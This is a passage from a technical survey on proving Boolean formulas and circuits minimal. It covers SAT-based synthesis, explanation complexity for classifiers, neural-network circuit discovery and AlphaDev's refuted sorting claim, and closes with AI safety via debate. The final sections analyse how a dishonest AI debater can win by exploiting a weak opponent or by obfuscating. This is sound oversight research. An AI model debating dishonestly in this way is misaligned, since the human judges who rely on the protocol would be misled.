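Not all Horn functions are coverable, as the four-variable example shows. Hellerstein and Kletenik prove that ess(f) can be too low by a factor of order √n for Horn functions, but never by a factor of more than n. The limit of n comes from writing each clause as a rule and counting only the different conditions, or *bodies*. In the example, "if w, then x" and "if w, then y" have the same body, so the five clauses have only four bodies. Each body needs at most n clauses, one for each possible conclusion, and ess(f) is at least the minimum number of bodies. Boros and colleagues prove that a version of ess(f) for bodies equals the minimum number of bodies for Horn functions in which every clause has a conclusion. They suggest that this partly explains why the number of bodies can be minimized in polynomial time although the number of clauses cannot, unless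 P = NP.

One can also prove that every minimum CNF must contain a particular clause. Resolution is the rule that derives A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ x̄. Liberatore (2022), in *Superredundancy*, considers all the clauses that resolution can derive from a CNF. If one of these clauses is not implied by the others, it occurs in every minimum CNF. In the example, x̄ ∨ ȳ ∨ z is the only derivable clause that is false on 0110, so every minimum CNF contains it.

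### Removing gates one variable at a time

For circuits, the main structural method is *gate elimination*. It fixes an input variable to a constant, counts how many gates become unnecessary, and repeats this with the remaining circuit. Schnorr used it to prove that the parity of n variables needs 3(n − 1) gates in circuits of two-input ANDs and ORs, where NOTs are free. The argument for n ≥ 2 goes as follows:

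1. In a smallest circuit for parity, take a gate g whose inputs are two variables x and y, possibly negated.
2. The variable x must also feed another gate h. Otherwise, we could fix y so that g became constant, and the output would no longer depend on x. But parity depends on x whatever the values of the other variables.
3. Now fix x instead, so that g becomes constant. Both g and h are then unnecessary, because an AND or OR with a constant input is either constant itself or equal to its other input.
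4. The output still depends on the other variables, so g is not the output gate and must feed some gate. If it feeds a gate other than h, that gate is also unnecessary. If it feeds only h, then h has two constant inputs and is constant, so any gate that h feeds is unnecessary.

Fixing one variable therefore removes at least three gates and leaves a circuit for the parity of the other n − 1 variables or its negation. The same argument applies again until one variable is left. The bound is exact because (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬(xy) computes the parity of two variables with three gates, not counting the NOT. The eight-gate circuit for three variables at the beginning has two NOTs, and its other six gates are the minimum.

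In *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*, Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) turned this proof into an efficient algorithm that takes any circuit with fewer than 3(n − 1) gates and finds an input on which it fails to compute parity. Gate elimination has also produced the best lower bounds for explicit functions against unrestricted circuits, but these are only about 5n gates with AND, OR and NOT, and about 3.1n if all two-input gates are allowed. For most functions, nobody knows a structural argument that gives the exact minimum.

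### Searching with counterexamples

A computer search can prove minimality without any insight into the function. Its main tool is a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment of values to variables that satisfies a formula, or reports that none exists. To look for a circuit with r gates, one writes a formula whose variables describe the type of each gate and where its inputs come from. Other variables give the value of every gate on each input for which the circuit must be correct. Any assignment that satisfies the formula describes a circuit with r gates that is correct on those inputs.

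If the function has only a few inputs, the formula can include every row of the truth table. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) does this for a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, which has four inputs and therefore only 16 rows. For larger functions, one can start with an empty list of inputs and add rows only when they are needed:

1. Ask the solver for a candidate of the chosen size that gives the right output on every input in the list. If there is none, stop, because no object of this size is equivalent to the original.
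2. Ask the solver for an input on which the candidate differs from the original. If there is none, stop, because the candidate is a smaller equivalent.
3. Otherwise, add this counterexample input to the list and return to step 1.

The question in step 2 is also a satisfiability problem. It can be encoded as a combined circuit, called a *miter*, which gives both circuits the same inputs and outputs 1 when any of their outputs differ. Averkov, Belova and colleagues use miters in *Cirbo* (2024), an open-source tool for analyzing and building circuits.

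The loop resembles the learning algorithm described earlier, but it uses one candidate at a time instead of a majority vote. Each counterexample is new, because the candidate was right on all the inputs already in the list. The loop therefore always ends, although it may go through all 2ᵈ inputs of a function with d variables.

Suppose we want to know whether xy ∨ x̄z has an equivalent formula of size at most 3. The loop could run like this, with inputs in the order xyz:

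| Round | Candidate | Counterexample input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the constant 0 | 110 | 1 |
| 2 | x | 101 | 0 |
| 3 | y | 010 | 0 |
| 4 | xy | 001 | 1 |
| 5 | none | | |

After four rounds, no formula of size 3 or less fits the list. On all four inputs, z is the opposite of y, so we can replace z with ȳ in any formula that fits the list without changing its size or its outputs on those inputs. The result is a formula for "x equals y", because the four inputs contain every combination of x and y. Such a formula must contain x, x̄, y and ȳ, so its size is at least 4. We can therefore prove that xy ∨ x̄z is minimum using only four of the eight rows of the truth table.

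### Checking the solver's answer

A solver usually rules out candidates by a long series of case distinctions rather than by such a short argument, and it answers only "unsatisfiable". Goldberg and Novikov, in *Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas*, point out that complex solvers are unlikely to be free of bugs. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment, but a user who sees only "unsatisfiable" has to trust the solver.

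Solvers can therefore record a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. In the RUP format, from *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, the proof is a list of clauses, each of which must follow from the original formula and the clauses before it. To check a clause, the program sets all its literals to false. It then repeatedly finds a clause in which every literal but one is false and makes the remaining literal true, until it reaches a contradiction. The proof ends with the empty clause, which is always false, so the original formula is unsatisfiable.

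The list of inputs and this proof together certify that no smaller candidate exists. The checker must evaluate the original on every input in the list, build the formula that describes the candidates, and verify the proof. It must also check that the formula leaves out no relevant candidate. For example, *Leveraged Learning* (2026) speeds up its search by requiring every gate to feed a later gate or an output, and by forbidding two gates with the same truth table. Neither condition excludes a minimum circuit, but a condition that wrongly excluded circuits could lead the solver to certify a false claim.

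The proof can be very long even if the list is as short as the anti-checkers described earlier, because the number of circuits to rule out grows exponentially with their size. The claim that no small circuit fits a given list is a coNP statement, and no known proof system has short proofs for all true coNP statements. Hirahara's hardness result for truth tables with "don't care" rows suggests that no such system exists, because such a table is a list of inputs with required outputs. *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* describes a tool that verified some proofs of unsatisfiability more than 1,600 gigabytes long.

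### How large the proven circuits are

In *Circuit Minimization with Exact Synthesis* (2023), Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider put the limit of SAT-based exact synthesis at about ten gates. Results for complete families of small functions fit this estimate. Averkov, Emdin and colleagues report in *Simplifier* (2025) that Donald Knuth computed the minimum circuit size of every function with four or five inputs and one output. They used SAT solvers to build a database of circuits with three inputs and three outputs.

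Such projects can run one search for a whole class of functions. If NOTs are free, negating inputs, reordering inputs or negating the output does not change the minimum size, so the 65,536 functions with four inputs and one output fall into 222 classes.

| Functions | Gates counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 inputs, 1 output | any two-input gates | exact minimum for every function |
| 4 inputs, 1 output | ANDs, with free NOTs | minimum proved for all 222 classes; the hardest two need 10 gates |
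| 3 inputs, 3 different outputs | AND, OR, XOR, NOT and their negated versions | minimum proved for all 2,763,520 functions; at most 8 gates |
| 3 inputs, 3 different outputs | ANDs, with free NOTs | minimum proved for about five sixths of the functions; circuits with at most 11 gates for the others |

The values in the second row come from *Leveraged Learning*, which takes them from earlier work and stresses that they are all proven minimums. In the last row, the solver often failed to rule out smaller circuits or ran without returning an answer. These functions' truth tables have only eight rows, so the difficulty comes from the number of gates. There are about 10¹⁹ ways to connect ten AND gates to three inputs and to each other, counting different orders of the same gates separately. An eleventh gate multiplies this number by 312. The *Cirbo* paper says it is infeasible in practice to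 show that a given function with ten inputs has no circuit with 40 gates.

Methods for other kinds of circuit have similar limits. *Provably optimal exact gate synthesis from a discrete gate set* (2025) uses SAT solvers to find minimum quantum circuits and reversible circuits, in which the inputs can always be recovered from the outputs. The method reproduced most of the known small circuits, including some that had taken researchers 20 years to find, but it cannot handle large ones.

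One can also give the whole minimization problem to a solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), which accepts statements of the form "there is a circuit such that, for all inputs, ...". *Applying Practice to Theory* (2008) tried this on the multiplication of 3 × 3 Boolean matrices, for which the ordinary method uses 27 ANDs and 18 ORs. The solver proved that ten gates are not enough but could not rule out any larger number. *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers* (Calò, 2023) applies QBF solvers to formulas of any shape, mainly because shorter formulas are easier to translate into natural language.

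### Shrinking circuits too large for a proof

Exact synthesis can still improve small parts of larger circuits. In 2022, Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin developed a method that repeatedly selects a small subcircuit, uses a SAT solver to look for a smaller replacement, and inserts it if there is one. The *Cirbo* paper gives the example of a circuit that adds five bits, which the method reduces from 12 gates, when built from standard adders, to 11.

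A replacement does not always have to compute the same function as the old subcircuit. For example, a subcircuit that receives xy and x ∨ y never receives 1 and 0, so its output for that combination does not matter. Other changes inside a subcircuit may not affect the final output. In *Circuit Minimization with QBF-Based Exact Synthesis*, Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider (2023) use QBFs to exploit all of this freedom, even when the subcircuit has several outputs. The solver looks for a replacement that keeps the whole circuit correct on all inputs. Their later tool, presented in *eSLIM*, first computes which outputs of the subcircuit are acceptable for each combination of its inputs. An ordinary SAT solver can then find the replacement, which makes the tool much faster.

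Simplifier avoids most of this work by looking up replacements in its database. It examines subcircuits with three inputs, and the number it examines grows only linearly with the size of the circuit. Averkov and colleagues report that it shrank circuits of ANDs and NOTs by another 4% on average after they had been processed by ABC, a leading optimization program. Circuits with a wider range of gates became 30% smaller on average.

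None of these tools proves that the final circuit is minimum. Even if every small subcircuit is as small as possible, changing a larger part may still save gates, just as an irredundant DNF may not be minimum. The best known circuit for a function can also be much larger than necessary. A programming contest at the International Workshop on Logic and Synthesis used the same 100 functions in 2023 and 2024. Using Cirbo, Averkov and colleagues reduced the best circuits from 2023 by 12% on average. For a function that computes the remainder in a division, the best circuit from 2023 had 1,158 gates, and they found one with 190.

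Espresso, a widely used program for shrinking DNFs, also gives no proof of minimality. Unlike the Quine–McCluskey method, it does not search through all possible choices of prime implicants. Instead it repeatedly shrinks terms, expands them in other directions and deletes any that are no longer needed. The four-term DNF from the beginning, xȳ ∨ x̄y ∨ xz̄ ∨ x̄z, shows how this can help when no single deletion is possible:

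1. The term x̄y is true on 010 and 011, but x̄z also covers 011. So x̄y can shrink to x̄yz̄, which covers only 010.
2. Dropping x̄ from x̄yz̄ gives yz̄, which also covers 110.
3. Now xz̄ is unnecessary, because xȳ covers 100 and yz̄ covers 110. Deleting it leaves xȳ ∨ yz̄ ∨ x̄z.

We know this DNF is minimum from the earlier argument about the inputs 100, 010 and 001, not from the steps that produced it. A DNF found by a fast heuristic is minimum if its size equals a separately proved lower bound. If it is larger than the bound, we cannot tell from these two numbers alone whether a smaller DNF exists.

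## Optimality claims made by and about AI systems

Researchers who explain AI models often look for the shortest formula, the fewest input features or the smallest part of a neural network that accounts for a model's behavior. AI systems also find programs that people present as the shortest possible. How hard a claim of minimality is to check depends largely on whether it covers one input, a list of inputs or every possible input.

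### The shortest faithful explanation of a classifier

A classifier assigns a label to each input, such as "approve" or "reject" to a loan application. If its inputs and output are all 0 or 1, it computes a Boolean function, which a formula can describe. Jaakkola came to MEE through explanations of such classifiers. A *global* explanation describes what the classifier does on all inputs, while a *local* one accounts for its output on a single input. Jaakkola argues that a completely faithful global explanation amounts to a formula for the same function, because it must describe the output on every input. Such an explanation can be improved only by making it easier to understand, and size is one natural measure of that. If size means the number of variable occurrences, finding the best global explanation is the same as finding a minimum formula, so the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of MEE applies directly.

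Size is an imperfect measure of clarity. Some people may find xy ∨ xz easier to read than the shorter x(y ∨ z). But whatever measure is used, checking that the explanation is faithful would still be coNP-hard.

In *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) studied local explanations. If a formula ψ is true on an input s, a local explanation is a smallest formula χ that is true on s and implies ψ. If ψ is false on s, it is a smallest formula χ that is false on s and is implied by ψ. Size counts connectives and negations as well as variable occurrences.

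For example, let ψ = xy ∨ x̄z, with inputs in the order xyz. On 110, ψ is true, and xy is a local explanation. On 000, ψ is false, and x ∨ z is a local explanation, because ψ is false whenever x and z are both 0. No single literal is a local explanation in either case.

χ can be any formula, but some smallest explanation of a true output is always an AND of literals. Fixing each variable of an explanation χ to its value in s makes χ true, and therefore ψ. So the AND of the literals that fix these values is also an explanation, and it uses each variable only once. (One negation sign is enough for all the negated variables, since x̄ȳ is the same as ¬(x ∨ y).) The problem is then Shortest Implicant Core with X describing the whole input.

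Jaakkola and colleagues prove that deciding whether a local explanation of size at most k exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. As in the earlier reduction to Shortest Implicant Core, they start from a statement ∃v ∀y: F(v, y) and use pᵢ and qᵢ to encode the choice of vᵢ. The formula is

(p₁ ∨ q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ qₙ) ∧ (F ∨ p₁q₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙqₙ),

where F has pᵢ in place of vᵢ, and the input sets every variable to 1. An explanation with n literals again contains exactly one of pᵢ and qᵢ for each i, and one exists exactly when the quantified statement is true. Here F needs only the p variables, because if an explanation contains qᵢ and pᵢ is 1 anyway, pᵢqᵢ makes the last part true. In the 2025 journal version of *Explainability via Short Formulas*, they show that the problem is already this hard for DNFs.

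If ψ is a CNF that is true on the input, the problem is only NP-complete. To check that a term implies a CNF, one can substitute the term's values and see whether each clause becomes true or contains both a variable and its negation. By symmetry, explaining a false output of a DNF is also NP-complete. This helps when only one output needs an explanation, as in Jaakkola and colleagues' example of insurance decisions, where people typically want reasons for rejections.

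They also built a tool using answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose solvers can handle problems at the second level. In one experiment, they took arrangements of n queens on an n × n board in which no queen attacked another, and moved one queen to a wrong row. For n from 8 to 24, the smallest explanation of why the arrangement failed was either a single misplaced queen or a pair of queens attacking each other. In another experiment, they explained why a set of vertices in a graph was or was not dominating, meaning that every vertex outside the set has a neighbor in it. The solver handled graphs with 100 to 550 vertices when the set was dominating, but only 10 to 50 when it was not. Running times tended to grow exponentially with size.

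Giving up complete faithfulness can avoid the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (2023) finds, for each length, a formula with the fewest errors on a given dataset. On three datasets, the formulas had lengths of 6, 8 and 7. Counting a candidate's errors takes one evaluation per data point, so the claim that no formula of that length makes fewer errors is in coNP. But the claim applies only to the given data, and longer formulas began to do much better on the training data than on the test data.

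### Features that decide one output or all outputs

Most classifiers are not formulas. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model whose features are 0 or 1:

- A *perceptron* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0.
- A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network with layers of units between the features and the output. Each of these units computes a weighted sum plus a constant and replaces negative results with 0.
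- A *free binary decision diagram* reads one feature at a time, follows a branch that depends on its value, and never reads the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case.

A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of features whose values guarantee that output, whatever the values of the other features. Barceló and colleagues proved the following results.

| Model | Checking a given sufficient reason | Is there one with at most k features? |
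|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Minimizing multilayer perceptrons is as hard as minimizing formulas because their units can act as logic gates. For inputs 0 and 1, max(0, x + y − 1) computes AND, and max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT.

To see why perceptrons are easy, take one that outputs 1 when

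5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 5 ≥ 0.

On the input 1111, the left side is 6. If we leave a feature out of the reason, it may change to 0, which lowers the left side by the feature's weight. Leaving out x₂, x₃ and x₄ can lower it by at most 6 in total, so x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself. In general, we leave out the features with the least effect first and stop before the left side could cross the threshold.

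Even for perceptrons, the question becomes hard if it covers all inputs. A set S of features is *globally sufficient* if the values in S determine the output on every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that checking this is coNP-hard for perceptrons. Suppose the features in S have weights 3, 5 and 9, the only other feature has weight 1, and the output is 1 when the sum is at least 9. The other feature matters only if some of the weights in S add up to exactly 8. Since 3 + 5 = 8, S is not globally sufficient. With a threshold of 7, S would be globally sufficient, because no combination of its weights adds up to 6. Deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

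Removing a sensor or a form field from a system leaves its decisions unchanged only if the remaining inputs form a globally sufficient set. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies this problem for systems described by circuits. If all combinations of input values can occur, there is only one smallest set, which contains exactly those inputs that can change the decision while all the others stay the same. Checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete, but one does not also have to choose which combination of inputs to remove.

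A system can have a choice of which inputs to keep when some combinations of input values cannot occur. If two inputs are always equal, for example, it can keep either one and remove the other. Simas proves that in this setting, finding a sufficient set within a given budget is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. As with formulas, the second quantifier comes from having to choose among candidates that are each hard to check.

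Simas also shows how a claim of minimality can depend on the inputs it covers, using a fixed digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On the 510 distinct inputs in a held-out test set, the smallest number of blocks that could recover every prediction was 11. On all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, it was 15. For each of the four additional blocks, there are two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions.

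Simas did not have to try all 4.3 billion inputs because the classifier had the structure of a decision tree. Each leaf has a set of allowed values for each block and covers every input whose blocks all have allowed values. To check whether a set of blocks is sufficient, one looks for two leaves with different predictions whose allowed values overlap on every block in the set. If there is no such pair, the set is sufficient.

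*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines local and global explanations for a wider range of models, including decision lists, Boolean circuits and ensembles. It uses parameterized complexity, the study of whether a problem becomes manageable when some quantity, such as the size of the explanation, is small.

### The smallest sufficient part of a neural network

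Other researchers try to explain a neural network by finding a small group of neurons that produces a certain behavior. They call these neurons and the connections among them a "circuit", but we will call them a subnetwork to avoid confusion with circuits of logic gates.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuit discovery in multilayer perceptrons. A subnetwork is *sufficient* for an input if, with all other neurons removed, it still gives the same output as the full network. It is *globally sufficient* if this holds for every input. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient subnetwork of at most *u* neurons is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for global sufficiency.

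The second result follows from a short reduction. As noted earlier, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether k terms of an always-true DNF already cover all inputs, even with three literals per term. The reduction turns such a DNF into a network with one input neuron per variable, one hidden neuron per term and one output neuron. The hidden neuron for xȳz, for instance, computes max(0, x − y + z − 1), which is 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if at least one hidden neuron is 1, so the full network always outputs 1. A subnetwork has to keep the input and output neurons, so only the hidden neurons, which correspond to terms, can be deleted. With n variables, a globally sufficient subnetwork with n + k + 1 neurons exists exactly when k terms cover all inputs.

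The same network shows that the smallest sufficient subnetwork may be much larger than the smallest network for the function. A network that always outputs 1 needs no hidden neurons if one may change the constant in the output neuron. But circuit discovery explains how a particular network works, so it may only select from its existing neurons. In this respect it resembles Irredundant rather than MEE.

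Adolfi and colleagues analyze several other searches, but the subnetwork problem above is the only one they prove Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

| What to find, within a size limit | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient subnetwork | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Neurons that change the output when fixed at a certain value | NP-complete | NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ |
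| Neurons that produce a target output when given their values from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Neurons that include at least one from every sufficient subnetwork | NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ |

A *quasi-minimal* subnetwork is easy to find for a single input. It is sufficient and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change the output. We can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back, which takes at most one evaluation per neuron. The result may still contain many unnecessary neurons, so quasi-minimality is a much weaker guarantee than irredundancy, where no single part is removable.

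Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method proposed by Conmy and colleagues in 2023 also removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect. They suggest that such methods find quasi-minimal subnetworks, and that this helps explain why a subnetwork can match a model on test inputs but fail elsewhere. That explanation is plausible, but worst-case hardness does not prove it for trained networks, which might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest that they don't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

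### Short sorting programs

In 2023, Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a system that used reinforcement learning to search for short assembly programs that sort a few numbers. For three numbers, it found a program with 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Its developers also reported a brute-force proof that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3". Within weeks, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs as counterexamples.

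An exhaustive search rules out only the programs it covers. If Neri's programs are correct, either the search contained an error or it did not cover all the instructions Neri used. Anyone who claims that a program is the shortest possible therefore has to state which instructions are allowed, just as anyone who makes such a claim about a formula has to state whether the smaller equivalent must be a DNF.

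A proposed program for three numbers is easy to check for correctness if it only compares and copies numbers. Such a program treats 2, 7, 5 exactly as it treats 1, 3, 2, because all the comparisons have the same results, so one test for each possible order is enough. There are six orders without ties, six with exactly two equal numbers, and one with all three equal, which makes 13 tests. This argument fails if the program also does arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, there would then be 2⁹⁶ inputs to consider.

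When the number of inputs is fixed, a short list of tests can check the "for all inputs" part of the claim. The difficulty is the number of programs. If each instruction could take 80 forms, there would be about 3 × 10³⁰ programs with 16 instructions. A search can avoid most of them by merging partial programs. If two partial programs of the same length leave the same numbers and comparison results in the processor on each of the 13 tests, any continuation works for both or for neither, so the search needs to keep only one.

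*Sorting networks* allow only one operation, a comparator, which takes two positions and puts the smaller number first. By the *zero-one principle*, which *The Takeoff Towards Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) credits to Knuth's presentation, a network sorts all inputs of length n if it sorts all 2ⁿ strings of zeros and ones. This holds because if a network leaves a number u before a smaller one, we can replace every number in the input that is at least u with 1 and all others with 0. The comparators still move the values the same way, so a 1 ends up before a 0.

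The principle does not hold for all sorting programs. For example, a program could sort three numbers a, b, c correctly except when a < b < c, in which case it reverses them. It would pass all eight tests with zeros and ones, since three such values are never all different, but it would fail on 1, 2, 3.

Checking a sorting network for nine numbers takes 512 tests. Proving that 25 comparators is the minimum is much harder, because there are 36 possible comparators and therefore about 2 × 10³⁷ sequences of 24 to rule out. A computer search produced such a proof. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*, report that the search took more than ten years of processor time and generated 27 gigabytes of proof data. They built a formally verified program to check the proof. Their first version could check the proof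 for eight numbers in a couple of days but was too slow for nine. The optimized version verified the full proof.

Each of these proofs applies to a single length n. If n is not fixed, the number of tests grows exponentially with n, and deciding whether a given network sorts correctly is coNP-complete.

### A two-move game for checking minimality

Suppose an AI system claims that a formula C is minimum, and a judge has time to evaluate formulas but not to search for smaller ones. The judge can ask two other systems to play the following game.

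1. The *challenger* names a formula D that is smaller than C.
2. The *defender* names an input x.
3. The judge evaluates C and D on x. If the outputs differ, the defender wins. If they are the same, the challenger wins.

The game follows the quantifiers in the claim "for every smaller D, there is an x on which C and D differ". The challenger names D, and the defender replies with x. The defender can always win if C is minimum, but otherwise the challenger can win by naming a smaller D that is equivalent to C.

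For example, let C be the earlier formula xy ∨ x̄z ∨ yz. If the challenger names xy ∨ yz, the defender can win with the input 001. But if the challenger names xy ∨ x̄z, the defender has no winning input, so C is not minimum.

The judge only has to compare the sizes of C and D and evaluate both formulas on one input, without deciding whether they are equivalent. If C has 1,000 variable occurrences, evaluating both means looking up and combining fewer than 2,000 values.

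*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed games of this kind as a way for people to supervise AI systems that can do things people cannot check directly. If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in Σₙᵖ after n moves, so two moves are enough for Σ₂ᵖ. With polynomially many moves, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In the formula game, the challenger argues "yes" to the Σ₂ᵖ question "does C have a smaller equivalent?"

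However, perfect play can require very hard searches. Finding a suitable x is an NP problem, since x is a counterexample to equivalence. Finding a suitable D is harder, because even a polynomial-time challenger with an NP oracle cannot find a smaller equivalent of every formula that has one, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Running such a challenger repeatedly, and checking each step with the oracle, would shrink any formula to a minimum one and so solve MEE in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

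The outcome of a game is therefore only as reliable as the losing player:

| | With perfect play | How the wrong side can win |
|---|---|---|
| C is minimum | the defender wins | the defender fails to find an input on which C and D differ |
| C is not minimum | the challenger wins | the challenger fails to find a smaller equivalent |

A defender's victory rules out only the formula the challenger named. Even many victories are weak evidence of minimality if the challenger is bad at finding smaller equivalents. For example, a challenger that only deletes terms or literals loses every game about the earlier DNF xȳ ∨ x̄y ∨ xz̄ ∨ x̄z, which deletions alone cannot shrink to its minimum size. One could test a challenger on formulas made by enlarging smaller ones, but success there might not carry over to formulas that arise in other ways.

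### Debaters with limited computation

In the original debate proposal, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. These protocols could help with a claim of minimality that rests on a computation the debaters can carry out, such as a search through a manageable number of candidates, but they do not provide such a computation where none exists.

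Debate can also reduce the judge's work, the subject of *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). In the formula game, the defender can write down the value of every gate in C and D on the input x, so the judge does not have to evaluate either formula. If a value is wrong, the challenger points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. With a million gates, naming the gate takes about 20 bits, and giving its value and those of its two inputs takes three more.

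A harder problem is that a dishonest player can sometimes make an easy move that forces an honest one into an infeasible search. Suppose C contains a complicated formula F and is true on only a few inputs, which are hard to find. The challenger can name the constant "false" without effort, but to refute it the defender has to find an input that makes C true, which is a satisfiability problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this kind of imbalance in debates where a debater breaks a problem into smaller ones. Under certain stability assumptions, its protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. This guarantee is relative to the opponent's computation, so it does not help if neither debater can find the smaller formula.
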